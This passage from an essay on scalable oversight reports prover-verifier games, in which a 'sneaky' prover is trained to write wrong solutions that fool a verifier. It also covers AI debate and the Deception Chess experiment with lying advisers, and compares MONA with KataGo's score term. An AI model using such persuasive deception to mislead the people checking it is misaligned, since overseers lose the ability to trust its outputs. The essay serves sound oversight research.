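The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements. OpenAI reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a checker is most useful. The time limit probably made the effect larger, but an overseer with thousands of solutions to check would also be short of time.

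The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in a helpful role, where it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role, where it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The next round's verifier also learned from these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

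Kirchner and colleagues tried two ways of combining correctness with persuasiveness. The table shows the rewards for the helpful role, using made-up verifier scores, each given as the difference from the average score for the same problem.

| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | Reward that puts persuasiveness first | Reward that puts correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
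| Correct but hard to follow | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong but slightly convincing | +0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |

The rewards in the middle column score a correct solution that is hard to follow below a wrong one that looks fairly good, yet this version trained better than the one that put correctness first. With that version, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of finding the error.

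After several rounds of training, people could check the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and the model was much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The contractors had taken no part in the training, so the result suggests that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. The evidence about the sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, but this came from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain the decline.

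The researchers also varied the gap in ability, which they measured by the computing used to train each model initially.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, poor accuracy and nearly meaningless solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same course of training as in the main experiment |
| Equal | Accurate but hard-to-read solutions, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

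A very weak verifier did badly, perhaps because it could not check anything. More surprisingly, a verifier equal to the prover also did badly. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they allow that better training settings might have improved the results in both cases. If their explanation is right, a checker's independence matters as well as its strength. Similarly, other Go programs were poor checks on KataGo because they misjudged the same rings.

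This method needs an answer key, because the training depends on checking which solutions are correct. Schoolbook problems have one, but most of the October manuscripts did not even have a formal proof. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing will carry over to problems without known answers, but they did not test this.

They also suspected that the legibility tax was partly avoidable. Their model had to find an answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to be clear may have interfered with its reasoning. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and a second rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) developed this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then left it unchanged while they trained a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check.

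In mathematics, a translated proof need not describe how the solver found the answer, because its validity doesn't depend on where it came from. When nobody can prove a choice right, it does matter whether the explanation describes how the system made it. A translator might say, as Fan did, that move 37 joined Black's stones into a network. Readers can easily follow this explanation, but they can't check whether the network is worth more than the territory Black offered in return. By contrast, they can easily check a warning about one of KataGo's rings by looking at the board.

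### Strong advisers and a weak judge

If one system's explanation might mislead, a second system could point out its flaws. Debate applies this idea by having two strong systems argue for different answers while a weaker judge decides. It rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, tried a version of this with people on LessWrong. A weak player faced a stronger opponent and received advice from three players who were better than both. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. In the first game, Alex A played the chess program Komodo 12. Someone other than Zane privately assigned the advisers' roles at random, and Zane was the honest one.

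The player could not follow the majority, because two of the three advisers were lying. An adviser's record would not have helped much either. Most positions in a chess game have several acceptable moves, so a liar can give good advice for 30 moves and save the bad advice for the one position where it decides the game.

The simple calculation below shows how demanding this is. It assumes that a game has a few critical positions and that the player loses if they follow a liar's advice in any of them.

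| Chance of following the honest adviser each time | No fatal mistake in 5 critical positions | No fatal mistake in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (a random choice) | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time would look impressive in a debate about a single question, but would lose two games out of three here. In real games a mistake is less likely to be decisive, because the opponent makes mistakes too. Still, an overseer of a system that acts many times has the same problem, and tests with one question at a time will overstate the overseer's reliability.

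A single game cannot show how often honest advice prevails. That would require repeating the experiment many times, with larger and larger skill gaps between the player and the advisers. Zane's games do not seem to have produced such figures.

The gap should matter less when the honest adviser can prove on the board that the liar's move is bad. Suppose the liar recommends a capture that loses a queen eight moves later. The weak player cannot see that far, but can follow the line if the honest adviser shows it one move at a time and challenges the liar to improve on it. If the recommended move instead leads to a slightly worse position 50 moves later, the honest adviser has no such line to show, and the player can only compare two confident opinions. A stronger liar can tell more lies of this second kind.

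It is also hard to decide how much time the experiment should allow. If the advisers have time to play out every disputed line, the test becomes another way of checking results. But a player who is too rushed may lose because they are confused by the notation or the rules, even with three honest advisers.

Kirchner and colleagues summarise the mixed results of debates about texts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a short debate did not help people answer hard reading questions under time pressure. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who was honest half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported that debaters optimised only to be persuasive helped both people and weaker language models find the right answer.

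Most of these studies used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters supported their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. This is closer to the lost queen than to move 37, because the judge can accept the evidence without trusting either side. The debaters also knew more than the judge but were not necessarily better at reasoning, so the experiments are a poor guide to how debate would work when the judge could read everything and still not understand it.

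### The price compared with KataGo's score term

KataGo's score term also changes the program's objective so that people can follow its play more easily. A professional who counts points can make more sense of a program that avoids giving them away. But Wu limited the term so that a certain loss could never be worth more than a certain win.

The prover's reward had no such limit, so it could rank a correct but unclear solution below a wrong one. A version that put correctness first, much as KataGo puts winning first, trained less well. MONA goes further than either because the overseer's approval replaces all later rewards instead of adding a little to them. MONA's nearest equivalent to the weight on KataGo's score term is the number of future steps whose rewards count in training. With the fewest steps, the overseer supplies all the foresight, and with the most, the system trains much as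 AlphaGo did.

How much these changes hurt performance depends on whether the original reward was right. Playing for extra points may weaken KataGo only a little, because the points protect it when its win probabilities are wrong. The MONA-trained coding model passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better code, because those tests were a poor measure of good code. In Go, the final result is exactly what the players want, so training with MONA would mostly have made the program weaker.

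The loss in performance is also easier to measure in Go, where KataGo could play against a copy of itself that lacked the score term. Kirchner and colleagues could measure the legibility tax because they had the answers to the maths problems. An overseer who uses MONA because the results are unreliable cannot check the loss in this way. To find out what a rejected strategy would have achieved, the overseer would have to let the system try it and then rely on the same results they did not trust.
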